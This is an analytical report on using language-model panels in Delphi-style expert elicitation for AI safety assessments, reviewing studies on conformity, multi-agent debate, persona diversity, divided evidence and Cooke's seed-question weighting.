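The developers could see a shared error unusually clearly in one item of the ransomware study because they could read the models' written reasoning. The worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. It then asked for the average ransom if attackers had AI help. The organisers meant the average among victims who pay, but the wording suggested an average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. That reading gives a starting point of 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000.

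The human panel started from $550,000. Four of the five panellists on each model started from about $165,000. Here are their first-round answers for the weakest level of AI help, in thousands of dollars, along with the answers they gave when the developers made the wording clearer:

| Persona | GPT-5.1, original | Opus 4.1, original | GPT-5.1, clearer | Opus 4.1, clearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 560 | 575 | 550 | 565 |
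| B | 180 | 175 | 575 | 575 |
| C | 180 | 180 | 550 | 580 |
| D | 171 | 170 | 575 | 575 |
| E | 180 | 170 | 575 | 560 |
| Average | 254 | 254 | 565 | 571 |

With the original wording, each panel averaged $254,000, less than half the human figure. An organiser who used the second model to check the first would have found that they agreed to the nearest thousand dollars, even though rival companies made them.

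The models' answer of $165,000 arguably followed the more literal reading, but the organisers needed a different figure. Multiplying $165,000 by the share of victims who pay would have counted the 30% twice.

The panellist with persona A took the intended reading on both models. The persona may have changed how the models reasoned about ransoms, but the match may also be luck. If one panellist in each panel had dissented at random, the two dissenters would have had the same persona one time in five.

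The two dissenters responded differently to feedback. The Opus 4.1 mediator's summary gave the lowest, average and highest figures and described one expert as notably higher. That dissenter cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, with the explanation "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." If the other four kept their answers, this moved the panel's average from $254,000 to $194,000, further from the intended quantity.

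The Opus 4.1 dissenter had little other information. The other panellists had used the $165,000 in their working, but their written reasons mentioned only such things as "modest increases". The mediator saw only those reasons, so the $165,000 figure, the one fact that would have exposed the misunderstanding, was never part of the exchange.

In the panel run on GPT-5.1, at least one panellist had written that its baseline already included the 30% payment rate. The dissenter kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others might be mixing the size of a ransom with the chance that a victim pays. This is how Delphi feedback should work, but there was no third round in which the other four could revise their answers. The final estimates on GPT-5.1 stayed further apart than those on Opus 4.1, which gave an organiser a reason to look into the question. With one example of each, we cannot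 tell whether GPT-5.1 changes its estimates less readily or its panellist had better information.

Clearer wording removed the error, and all ten panellists then started within 6% of $550,000. Real differences of opinion remained. For the strongest AI, the median was $700,000 on GPT-5.1 and $1 million on Opus 4.1, compared with $750,000 for the human panel.

Human experts also misread questions. In the malware workshop, Murray and colleagues had to exclude two of the nine experts after later conversations showed that the two had misunderstood what they were estimating. A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* observed that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. When they do, their answers tend to spread out, and somebody may notice. But eight of the ten simulated experts misread the ransom question in the same way, which made the correct answer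 look like an outlier from the consensus. All the GPT-5.1 panellists had noticed that the worksheet was inconsistent, but the procedure did not let them ask the organiser what the question meant.

### What agreement with experts can show

Scalable Delphi accepts that estimates of unobservable quantities cannot be checked directly, so it proposes testing conditions that any reliable estimator must meet: accuracy and good calibration on similar questions with known answers, and estimates that respond to evidence. It treats agreement with human experts and the quality of the reasoning as further support, and concludes that the panels pass.

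This is a sensible way to rule out bad panels, since a model that was guessing or reciting remembered scores would have done much worse on the benchmarks. But the claim to have passed is too generous on uncertainty, because ranges that miss the truth between 20% and 61% of the time are a poor guide to how much to rely on an estimate.

A pass is also evidence of reliability only if an unreliable panel would probably have failed. Suppose that both models are too optimistic about companies keeping their promises. They would still predict benchmark scores accurately, because an agent's score on Cybench doesn't depend on promises, and they would still adjust their estimates in response to new evidence. The panel would pass every test but give an assessor too high an estimate for the shutdown claim.

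Agreement with human experts may not fill this gap. Experts know about more than benchmarks, but the models learned from much the same literature as the experts. The sea-level study appeared in 2019, and the models' training data very probably included accounts of it. The malware study appeared after both models' training data ended, so, as the developers point out, the models cannot have copied its answers. But they could still have learned from the reports that the experts used to form those answers.

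Suppose misleading literature typically shifts the estimates of both a human panel and a model panel 10 points from the truth in the same direction, and each panel also has an unrelated error of its own, typically 4 points. The two panels would then typically be only √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, points apart, while each was about 10.8 points from the truth. An organiser who took the gap between the panels for the size of the error would underestimate the error by almost half.

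Disagreement between people and models can be more informative than agreement. The difference on the ransom question led the developers to discover a misreading that both models shared, and the difference on the number of attackers showed that at least one panel was badly wrong. When a model panel and a human panel agree, the organiser mainly learns that the model probably has no large error that the experts lack. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the experts had relied on information that was never public, such as confidential reports of past shutdowns, because the model could not have used the same source.

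## Experiments on feedback: what models do when shown the panel's answers

Agreement within a single panel is even harder to interpret after feedback, because each panellist has by then seen what the others answered.

Delphi's later rounds improve the group's answers only if, when panellists see the feedback, the unsure ones move towards the group and the better-informed ones keep their answers. Dalkey's holdouts and the people in Becker's decentralised networks behaved roughly like this, which is why their groups' answers improved.

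Suppose panellist i first answers sᵢ and then moves a fraction mᵢ of the way to the group's average, c. Averaging the new answers gives

new average = c − Cov(m, s)

where Cov(m, s) is the covariance between the fractions that panellists move and their first answers. If everybody moves by the same fraction, the covariance is zero and the average stays where it was, however close together the answers end up.

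Suppose the right answer for the shutdown claim is 70%, and five panellists answer 70%, 80%, 80%, 85% and 85%. The panellist who answered 70% has thought of a case in which a manager delayed a shutdown.

| Who moves halfway to the average | New average | New spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 5.5 points |
| Everybody | 80% | 2.7 points |
| Only the panellist at 70% | 81% | 3.7 points |
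| Everybody except the panellist at 70% | 79% | 4.6 points |

The spread falls whoever moves, and it falls least in the only case where the average improves.

Feedback helps a panel of language models only if two conditions hold on a given question: the panellists closer to the truth are more confident than the others, and the more confident panellists revise less. Good calibration doesn't guarantee the first condition. A model could be rightly more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, yet state the same confidence in its right and wrong answers to a single question. When fifty calls to one model share the same evidence, only chance and the persona can make one call better informed than another.

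There is some evidence for the second condition. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to keep its choice when its confidence was above a certain level. Below that level, it was very sensitive to opposing advice and gave that advice too much weight.

The other panellists also have to follow the one who knows more. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of models tended to compromise instead. They performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when told which member was the expert, and the problem was worse in larger teams.

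### Debate without a pull towards the truth

Most experiments on feedback between models use multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and usually their reasons, and then answer again. A majority vote decides the final answer. This is close to Delphi, except that the models usually choose between options rather than give probabilities.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of debate's benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. These are the average scores when every copy could see all the others' answers:

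| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting helped both models, and debate then undid some or all of the gain.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which belief works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of five panellists has an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. Each draws a ball, states that answer and puts the ball back. Everyone then adds one ball to their own urn for each answer they heard. On average they add 3.5 right balls and 1.5 wrong ones, so the expected share of right balls stays at 70%. But if three of the five draw a wrong ball in a particular debate, the share of right balls falls to 60% in all five urns.

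A process like this is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The panellists' beliefs converge, but on average they get no closer to the truth. This doesn't change the expected accuracy of a single panellist, but it can make a majority vote less accurate. Five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. If debate leads all five to the same answer without favouring the truth, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

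The theorem assumes that panellists count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons, so it leaves out what Delphi's organisers most hope for, that good reasons will persuade panellists. It is better read as describing what happens when reasons have no effect. In the experiments, average accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds, which suggests that reasons had little net effect.

Sometimes debate did worse than the theorem predicts. On simple arithmetic, five Qwen models scored 99% by voting without debate, but 67% after three rounds of debate. A single call scored 81%, so a debate that didn't change the models' average accuracy should have left the vote at about 81% even if they all ended up agreeing.

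To test how much a bias towards correct answers would help, the researchers froze each panellist's answer as soon as it was correct. This raised Qwen's average score to between 82% and 84%, but it requires knowing the correct answers. Two practical substitutes, which favoured the previous round's majority, did better than ordinary debate, but neither beat the 76.9% that Qwen reached by voting without debate. A follow-up, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), shows that more varied starting answers raise the chance of a correct result without changing how the debate works.

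### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Whether a round of feedback helps depends on how often panellists abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. If a share a of them start out right, accuracy rises only when

(1 − a) × (rate of wrong-to-right changes) > a × (rate of right-to-wrong changes)

In a panel that starts at 80% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one. Feedback therefore raises accuracy only if panellists are more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

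Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeated the test five times. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 8 points after two rounds of debate in all ten combinations of models. Several of these falls are within the margin of error, but it is hard to dismiss a fall in every combination. On general knowledge, accuracy fell from 40% to 28% in the group with one Llama and two Mistrals, but rose from 57.8% to 63.4% in the group with one of each model. On school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved.

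Across these debates, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model had given it. Wynn and colleagues also promised the models a payoff for correct answers, in case they were agreeing just to please, but this did not reduce the changes from right to wrong.

In these debates the others' answers and reasons varied freely, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a majority from that of an argument. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) controlled what each model saw. Four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions and then read answers, without reasons, from six invented peers. In one condition all six peers were right, in another all six gave the same wrong answer, and in the mixed condition three were right and the other three each gave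 a different wrong answer.

| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% (all peers wrong) |
| Wrong answers that became right | 32.7% | 51.5% (all peers right) |

The researchers conclude from increases of 47.3 and 18.8 points that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. This overstates the difference, because the mixed condition already favours the right answer by three votes to one. The final rates of 62.9% and 51.5% are much closer. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder.

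Even so, the results suggest that feedback would not help a panel that is already accurate. At the rates for mixed peers, it would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 68% of the panellists started out right. The effect also varied by model. When all six peers were wrong, Qwen abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma only 18.4%.

The models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure, so some revision would have happened without any information from the peers. Dalkey used control groups to guard against this problem in 1968. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses a modern version, comparing the effect of a peer's message with the effect of letting the model try again alone with the same amount of computation.

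Exchanging reasons does not always stop panellists from misleading one who is correct. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model judged answers and criticised each other's reasoning when they disagreed. In 35–40% of those disagreements, the others' faulty reasoning swayed the copy that had been right.

Conformity rates depend heavily on the set-up. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers, and the models adopted it only 13.3% of the time. Asking the models to reason first cut this to 6.7%. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), conformity was close to zero on a classic test in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment, one model, gpt-oss-120B, conformed strongly, presumably because it had learned what people do in that experiment.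 High rates in other studies may partly come from models recognising the experiment.

Delphi panellists, however, usually see a median a few points from their own estimate, on a question nobody can answer with certainty, rather than an obviously wrong majority. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models conformed readily to answers close to their own and hardly at all to distant ones. Ten peers had little more effect than five. Several rounds of small steps could therefore move a panel far from its first estimates, even to an answer that no panellist would have accepted at the start.

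### Whether anonymity matters to a model

Anonymity protects people who worry about their reputation or their boss. A language model has no reputation or boss, but it is trained on text written by people who do, so it may still imitate the deference that anonymity is meant to prevent.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told models that they were voting on whether to put a banana or an apple in a meeting room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that others preferred the other. Four of six models switched to the others' choice more often when told that the vote would be public under their name. GPT-5.1 did not, but it conformed much more when also told that the vote would affect its later evaluation. Neither fruit is correct, and the others' opinions were the same in each condition, so extra information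 from peers cannot explain the increases. An organiser who tells model panellists that someone will review their individual estimates could make them agree more without giving them any new information.

Delphi hides who gave each answer, but panellists still know which answer is their own, and this matters for models. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) paired copies of the same model and measured how often a copy switched to its peer's answer when the two disagreed. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched 80.0% of the time and kept its own answer 19.2% of the time, although both copies had the same information and so there was no reason to favour the peer's answer. When the researchers removed the labels that distinguished the model's own answer from its peer's, it switched 51.2% of the time and kept its own answer 48.8% of the time.

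Removing the labels also made the debate more useful, because changes from right to wrong fell by 64.3% and changes from wrong to right by only 14.9%. Some bias towards the peer appeared in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

In the 2025 study of overconfidence, a model that could not see its earlier choice changed its answer in up to 85% of cases after opposing advice. Including the panellist's own answer in an unlabelled list seems safer than hiding it altogether. The drawback for Delphi is that a panellist that doesn't know which answer it gave cannot deliberately keep it.

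Labels describing the other panellists can also sway a model. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, giving one of the mixed peers a title such as "research director" raised the rate of right-to-wrong changes from 15.6% to 20.6%. Soffer and colleagues changed only the description of a wrong answer's supporters, and found that models adopted the answer 19.6% of the time when the supporters were described as safety-aligned and 6.2% of the time when they were described as not safety-aligned. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models similarly preferred answers attributed to human experts over those attributed to other models.

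Larger models seem less affected by status, according to *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026). In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to the more capable GPT-4.1-nano 74–78% of the time, whichever had the higher assigned status.

A mixed panel has another problem if models favour their own family. Soffer and colleagues told models which family their peers belonged to. The models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it came from their own family and 6.9% of the time when it came from another. With unlabelled peers the rate was 13.3%, which is significantly higher than the 6.9% but not significantly lower than the 16.4%. A lone dissenter with the right answer did not help the models resist a wrong majority as it helps people. Averaged over three kinds of group label, a dissenter from the model's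 own group made almost no difference to how often the model followed a wrong majority from that group, and a dissenter from outside made it follow the majority more often. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Removing family labels may not hide an answer's origin, because the style can also reveal it. Soffer's team cite Panickssery and others, who found that models recognise and favour their own text. A neutral summary of everyone's reasons would hide most differences in style, although it would still have the style of the model that wrote it.

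### Personas that start far apart

Models could conform simply because they start with nearly the same views. If so, giving them personas with strongly different views might make them revise their answers more as people do. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tried this after running 1,980 sessions in which five models answered surveys on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models rated statements about aspects of a topic, such as the values at stake, and ranked possible policies. Two-thirds of the sessions included a discussion between the surveys.

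The measure of diversity was the average distance between two participants' sets of answers. Among people, it fell from 18.8 to 17.6 during their discussions. Among the models, it started at about 6.5 and rose very slightly. Groups with models from several companies started at about 9.5, about half the human starting figure.

For the persona trial, Flechtner sorted real participants' survey answers into five clusters per topic and turned each cluster into a description of someone's values. In 60 discussions on three topics, these personas raised the starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. The method partly explains the high figure, because five personas built from separate clusters will differ more than five people picked at random.

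The personas revised their views differently from people. When people discussed these topics, their agreement rose more on policies (by 0.104 on a correlation scale) than on the underlying considerations (by 0.077). Among the personas, agreement rose by 0.066 on considerations and did not change on policies. This is surprising because the prompts specified the considerations and left the policies open, so one might have expected the considerations to be harder to shift.

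Flechtner suggests that the models adjusted their considerations to fit their preferred policies. The trial is too small to establish that, and it cannot show whether the revisions were improvements because the topics had no right answer. But a Delphi panel could easily have the same problem. For example, an engineer persona and a lawyer persona might come to agree that customer contracts matter to the shutdown claim without either changing the probability it gives that claim.

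### Where exchange has helped

Schneider and Schramm (2025) ran the experiment most like a Delphi round with probabilities, and the result was modestly encouraging. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, they had groups of three models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. They scored the median forecast by log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better.

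| Group | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

The different models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the first change is statistically significant (p = 0.017, not corrected for the four tests). It is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 60.6% to 61.8%.

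The experiment was also meant to test whether feedback helps panellists pool distinct information. In the groups with different information, each model received its own facts from Metaculus comments. But the facts did not significantly improve first-round forecasts even when a model had all of them, so there may have been little worth pooling.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) let three small models from different companies chat until they agreed on an answer. When the models estimated how many disks were in a jar, the agreed answer had a squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of their first answers. Seeing the others' numbers without talking also helped, but less. Three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking, as in Schneider and Schramm's experiment.

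The researchers found gains from discussion in three other tasks: reviewing papers, spotting sabotage by an AI agent and forecasting football matches. The agreed football forecasts were more accurate than a plain average on 31 of 44 World Cup questions. This may partly be luck, because the favourites won 35 of the 44, and any discussion that made the models more confident in favourites would have scored well.

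In three of the four tasks, the best model alone still did better than the mixed groups that talked. This fits the mechanism Delphi relies on, as weaker models may have moved part of the way towards a stronger one. The result also limits how much we can expect feedback to add, although Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that the best model differed between tasks and nobody could have identified it in advance.

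Using different models seems to matter most, but it isn't enough, since Wynn's mixed groups often became less accurate. Those groups included much weaker models, whose bad arguments could mislead the stronger ones. It probably also helps if panellists can check each other's reasons. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic puzzles, found that valid reasoning led to corrections, while majority pressure suppressed them. Groups seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but doing so contributed more to their final accuracy than any other kind of change.

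Every panellist can test an argument about a logic puzzle step by step, but few arguments about the shutdown claim allow this. If panellists all have the emergency protocol, they can check a quotation from it. They have no such test for the claim that executives usually give in to commercial pressure.

### What a falling spread indicates

If the panellists' answers converge more than they would from simply answering again, the panellists have responded to the feedback. Often their individual answers have improved too. In the example of five panellists, if everyone moves halfway to the average, the average squared error of the individual answers falls from 130 to 107.5. But the squared error of the group's average stays at 100, so an organiser who reports only the average gains nothing.

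The spread also falls when a correct dissenter gives way, as one did on the ransom question. The figures an organiser normally sees look much the same in either case. The organiser also cannot rely on panellists' stated confidence in their new answers. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models that changed their answer to match unanimous peers were slightly less confident than those that changed it after seeing mixed answers, whether the change was right or wrong.

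An organiser could learn more by giving some panellists a false summary. Suppose the panel's real median is 80%, and a few panellists receive a made-up median of 60% with equally plausible reasons. If they move towards 60% as readily as the others move towards 80%, the panel's convergence is almost no evidence about the shutdown claim. If they resist the false figure and can point to evidence against it, their agreement on the real median deserves more weight.

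A spread that does not fall does not prove independence either. Flechtner's models did not converge, but they had started with very similar views. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), simulated people hardly changed their private numerical estimates after discussion, so any error they shared at the start would have remained. To measure how independent the panellists' errors are, an organiser should use first-round answers, which feedback has not yet affected.

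## Trials of remedies: other models, divided evidence, seed questions and human panellists

If the panellists' first-round errors are strongly correlated, the organiser can change the panel. The panellists already answer separately, so that part of the independence assumption needs no remedy. Mixing base models might make the errors less alike, giving panellists different documents provides distinct information, and including human panellists could do both. Seed questions do neither, but they can show how much error the panellists share.

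### Choosing models that fail differently

Models from different companies share many mistakes, so an organiser who can afford five models has to choose them carefully. Testing the candidates on questions with known answers would help show which mistakes they share, but such questions are scarce in AI safety. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models make different mistakes without such a test.

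The researchers collected repeated responses to 100 open-ended chat prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. For each pair of models, a program compressed two responses to the same prompt, first separately and then joined. If the joined text compresses much better than the separate texts, the responses share a lot of structure. Some of this comes from similar length or similar characters, so the researchers shuffled the bytes of every response, repeated the comparison, and removed whatever the shuffled versions could predict. They call the remainder inferred generative-process diversity. The name is a little too strong, since the measure uses only the text and a difference in house style could also affect it.

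On ten families of benchmarks, pairs of models that were more diverse by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often. The link was modest, with a rank correlation that averaged −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their responses. That accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. The correlation weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 with stronger measures of meaning. A version that removed each model's own general tendencies gave correlations between −0.25 and −0.28.

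Tieman and Markou also scored all 501,942 possible panels of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with random panels of equal accuracy. The diverse panels' majority vote was wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for the random panels, and right on 72.4%, compared with 71.6%. On the remaining questions, no three models agreed. Selecting for diversity therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten. The random panels also mixed models, so this gain is in addition to any gain from mixing itself.

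Nine-tenths of the wrong majorities remained. Tieman and Markou suspect that models have too little diversity to exploit because their training data and methods have converged. Tieman and Markou's measure can help an organiser avoid near-duplicate models, but it can't provide a model trained on different documents. They tested it only on questions with fixed answers, so its value for a panel that gives probabilities is unknown.

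### Giving panellists different evidence

Panellists that run on the same base model can have different information if the organiser gives them different documents. For the shutdown claim, one might read the emergency protocol and the test log, another the customer contracts, and a third the reports of past outages. Their errors could still be related, because the same model would read every document.

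A panel benefits from divided evidence only if its members pass on what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are problems where the facts everyone has favour a wrong answer, but the facts held by single members favour the right one when combined.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose between three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each student, so the group still had all eight between them. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the students had been warned that their information might differ. In one version of the experiment, support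 for one of the weaker candidates rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how many people know each fact. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and in a hidden profile they start out preferring the wrong answer.

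Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such problems for language models. Averaged over 15 models, groups with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single models that had all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. People also tried three of the problems:

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts |
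|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at drawing the conclusion from a full set of facts, but worse at assembling those facts. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on different problems.

The groups failed mainly because members did not mention facts that only they knew. On 18 of the problems, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussion. When Li and colleagues made every member state all its facts in its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. A less demanding procedure, in which each member shared one or two important facts and gave one reason why the favourite might be wrong, reached 80.0%. Merely prompting members to share everything raised accuracy to only 46.7% on the three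 problems in the table.

In Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, a program steers the discussion instead. At each turn it decides, for example, whether to ask for new evidence or to challenge the favourite, and it sends requests for evidence to the member who has spoken least. With simple fixed rules, this raised average accuracy across 12 models to 83%, compared with 26% when members took turns and 70% when every member had all the facts but could not discuss them. The advantage over having all the facts came mostly from small models. DeepSeek-v4-Pro improved only from 95.4% to 100%. (The steered groups' scores are all multiples of 1/45, so Babu's team probably ran them on fewer problems than the 65 behind the comparison figures.)

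These problems are a worst case, since their designers chose shared facts that mislead. Most of the documents behind a safety case will not mislead. But a median conveys no facts, so an organiser who divides the evidence should have each panellist list the relevant facts from its documents, and circulate the whole list, not just a summary, before the second round.

Dividing documents that the organiser already has adds nothing to what the panel as a whole could know. If the documents fit into one prompt, every panellist can have all of them from the start, which worked far better than ordinary discussion in the study by Li and colleagues. Dividing them makes more sense when they are too long for one prompt, or when confidentiality prevents one panellist from seeing everything. In those cases the first-round answers are not yet estimates of the leaf's probability given all the evidence, so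 the organiser should not average them as if they were.

### Testing panellists with seed questions

The best-known way to use seed questions, whose answers only the organiser knows, is risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes the model as having two scores, one for calibration and one for information.

Suppose the seeds ask how many hours various companies took to switch off a faulty service. For each company, an expert gives three figures: one that the true time has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers to 20 seeds should on average fall into the bins 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. The calibration score starts from

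T = 2 × sum over the bins of (actual count) × ln(actual count / expected count)

and converts T into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1. An expert with counts of 1, 6, 6 and 7, who was surprised seven times by how long a shutdown took, has a T of 17.5 and scores about 0.0006.

An expert's information score is higher when their ranges are narrow compared with a common background range. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

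Weighting panellists by their answers to seed questions has worked well with people. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panel scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

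The gain in the accuracy of the central estimate owes more to asking for ranges than to the weights. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a typical error 1.46 times that of pooling their full distributions equally and taking the median, and 1.65 times that of doing the same with weights. Pooling the distributions therefore cut the error by about 32%, and weighting cut what was left by about another 12%. (Cooke and his co-authors describe the total as a 65% reduction, but a ratio of 1.65 is a reduction of 39%.)

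Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried a version of seed-question weighting on language models. They used 20% of the questions in two exam benchmarks as seeds, and gave more weight to models that had assigned high probabilities to the right answers on those seeds. On the harder benchmark, a panel of three strong models was right 88.0% of the time with these weights and 86.0% with equal weights. When four more models of varying quality were added, the figures were 87.8% and 83.8%.

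The best single model in that larger panel was right 88.0% of the time, so the weights mostly undid the harm from including weaker models. But the weighted panel was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model.

If every panellist makes the same error, weights that add up to 1 leave it at full size, just as equal weights do. Cooke's weights are also relative, so if all the experts score 0.0006 and have equally narrow ranges, they get the same equal weights as experts who all score 1, unless the cut-off excludes everyone. An organiser who looked only at the weights would miss the most important result, that nobody on the panel was well calibrated.

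The organiser could detect a shared error from the seed questions. If all the panellists underestimate how long shutdowns took, the organiser can measure by how much and adjust the pooled estimate. This corrects only the part of the shared error that stays the same from question to question, and that part was small in the classification study by Li, Yu and Li.

A bad result on the seeds can also be misleading. Cooke's calibration score assumes that the seeds are unrelated. If ten of them concern services that went down in the same week because one cloud provider failed, an unusual week can make every expert look badly calibrated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as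 much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. As with panellists, adding more seeds helps only up to a limit. If the correlation underlying the seeds never falls below 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 unrelated ones.

### Finding seeds close to a safety claim

Zheng and Zhang took their seed questions from the same exam as their target questions. Someone assessing the shutdown claim cannot do this. Benchmark scores are easy to collect and may be good seeds for claims about what a model can do, but they are poor seeds for predicting what executives will do.

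Seed questions based on records of how organisations behaved under similar pressure would be closer to the leaf. An organiser could ask how long companies took to withdraw a profitable product after finding a fault, or what share of unannounced emergency drills finished on time. Unpublished records are best, because the models cannot have memorised them. The organiser should give the panellists the same kind of evidence for each seed as for the leaf, such as a written protocol and the result of one rehearsal. Developers could create more seed questions by having panels predict the results of drills before the drills take place.

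Using famous cases with settled answers as seed questions would make the panel look more accurate than it is. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions and found that the models did worse where the economists disagreed. Experts would probably disagree about many safety claims, so some seed questions should be ones that divided experts before the answer was known.

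Seed questions whose answers are quantities or percentages are more useful than those about single yes-or-no events. They show the size and direction of each error, and chance has little effect on a percentage based on a few hundred cases. With single events, as in Spiro's forecasting study, the shared outcome can make unrelated mistakes look highly correlated.

### Adding people to the panel

Human panellists can bring information that was never in any model's training data. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested a panel that combined a few senior experts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three phases:

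1. Gemini answered the questions from six published expert consensus documents on subjects such as concussion and low back pain. Its instructions limited it to public evidence from before each document. It reproduced 95% of the conclusions.
2. Six clinicians and Gemini separately rated 20 statements about chronic insomnia on a five-point scale and gave reasons. Gemini leaned the same way as the clinicians on 95% of them, presumably 19 of the 20.
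3. Two panels of six senior experts, with Gemini as an additional respondent, rated 143 statements about endurance running and 159 about strength training. They reached some form of consensus on more than 90%.

Speed and Metwally found that the reasons Gemini gave did not reflect practical experience. Gemini disagreed with the experts on four of the strength-training statements, all of which depended on judging a particular situation.

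The study measures agreement, not accuracy. None of the statements had an independently known answer, so the results cannot show whether the experts and Gemini made different errors. The 95% in the first phase is especially hard to interpret because Gemini's training data may have included the published conclusions, and an instruction to ignore later sources doesn't remove them from what a model has learned.

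The third phase was also a weak test of Delphi. It had only one round, so nobody revised an answer after feedback. One facilitator ran both panels, sorted everyone's reasons into categories and decided the borderline cases of consensus. Some statements counted as consensus even though their ratings varied, because the experts' reasons showed that they agreed about when the advice applied. Counting these statements is sensible for training advice but would not give an assessor a single probability.

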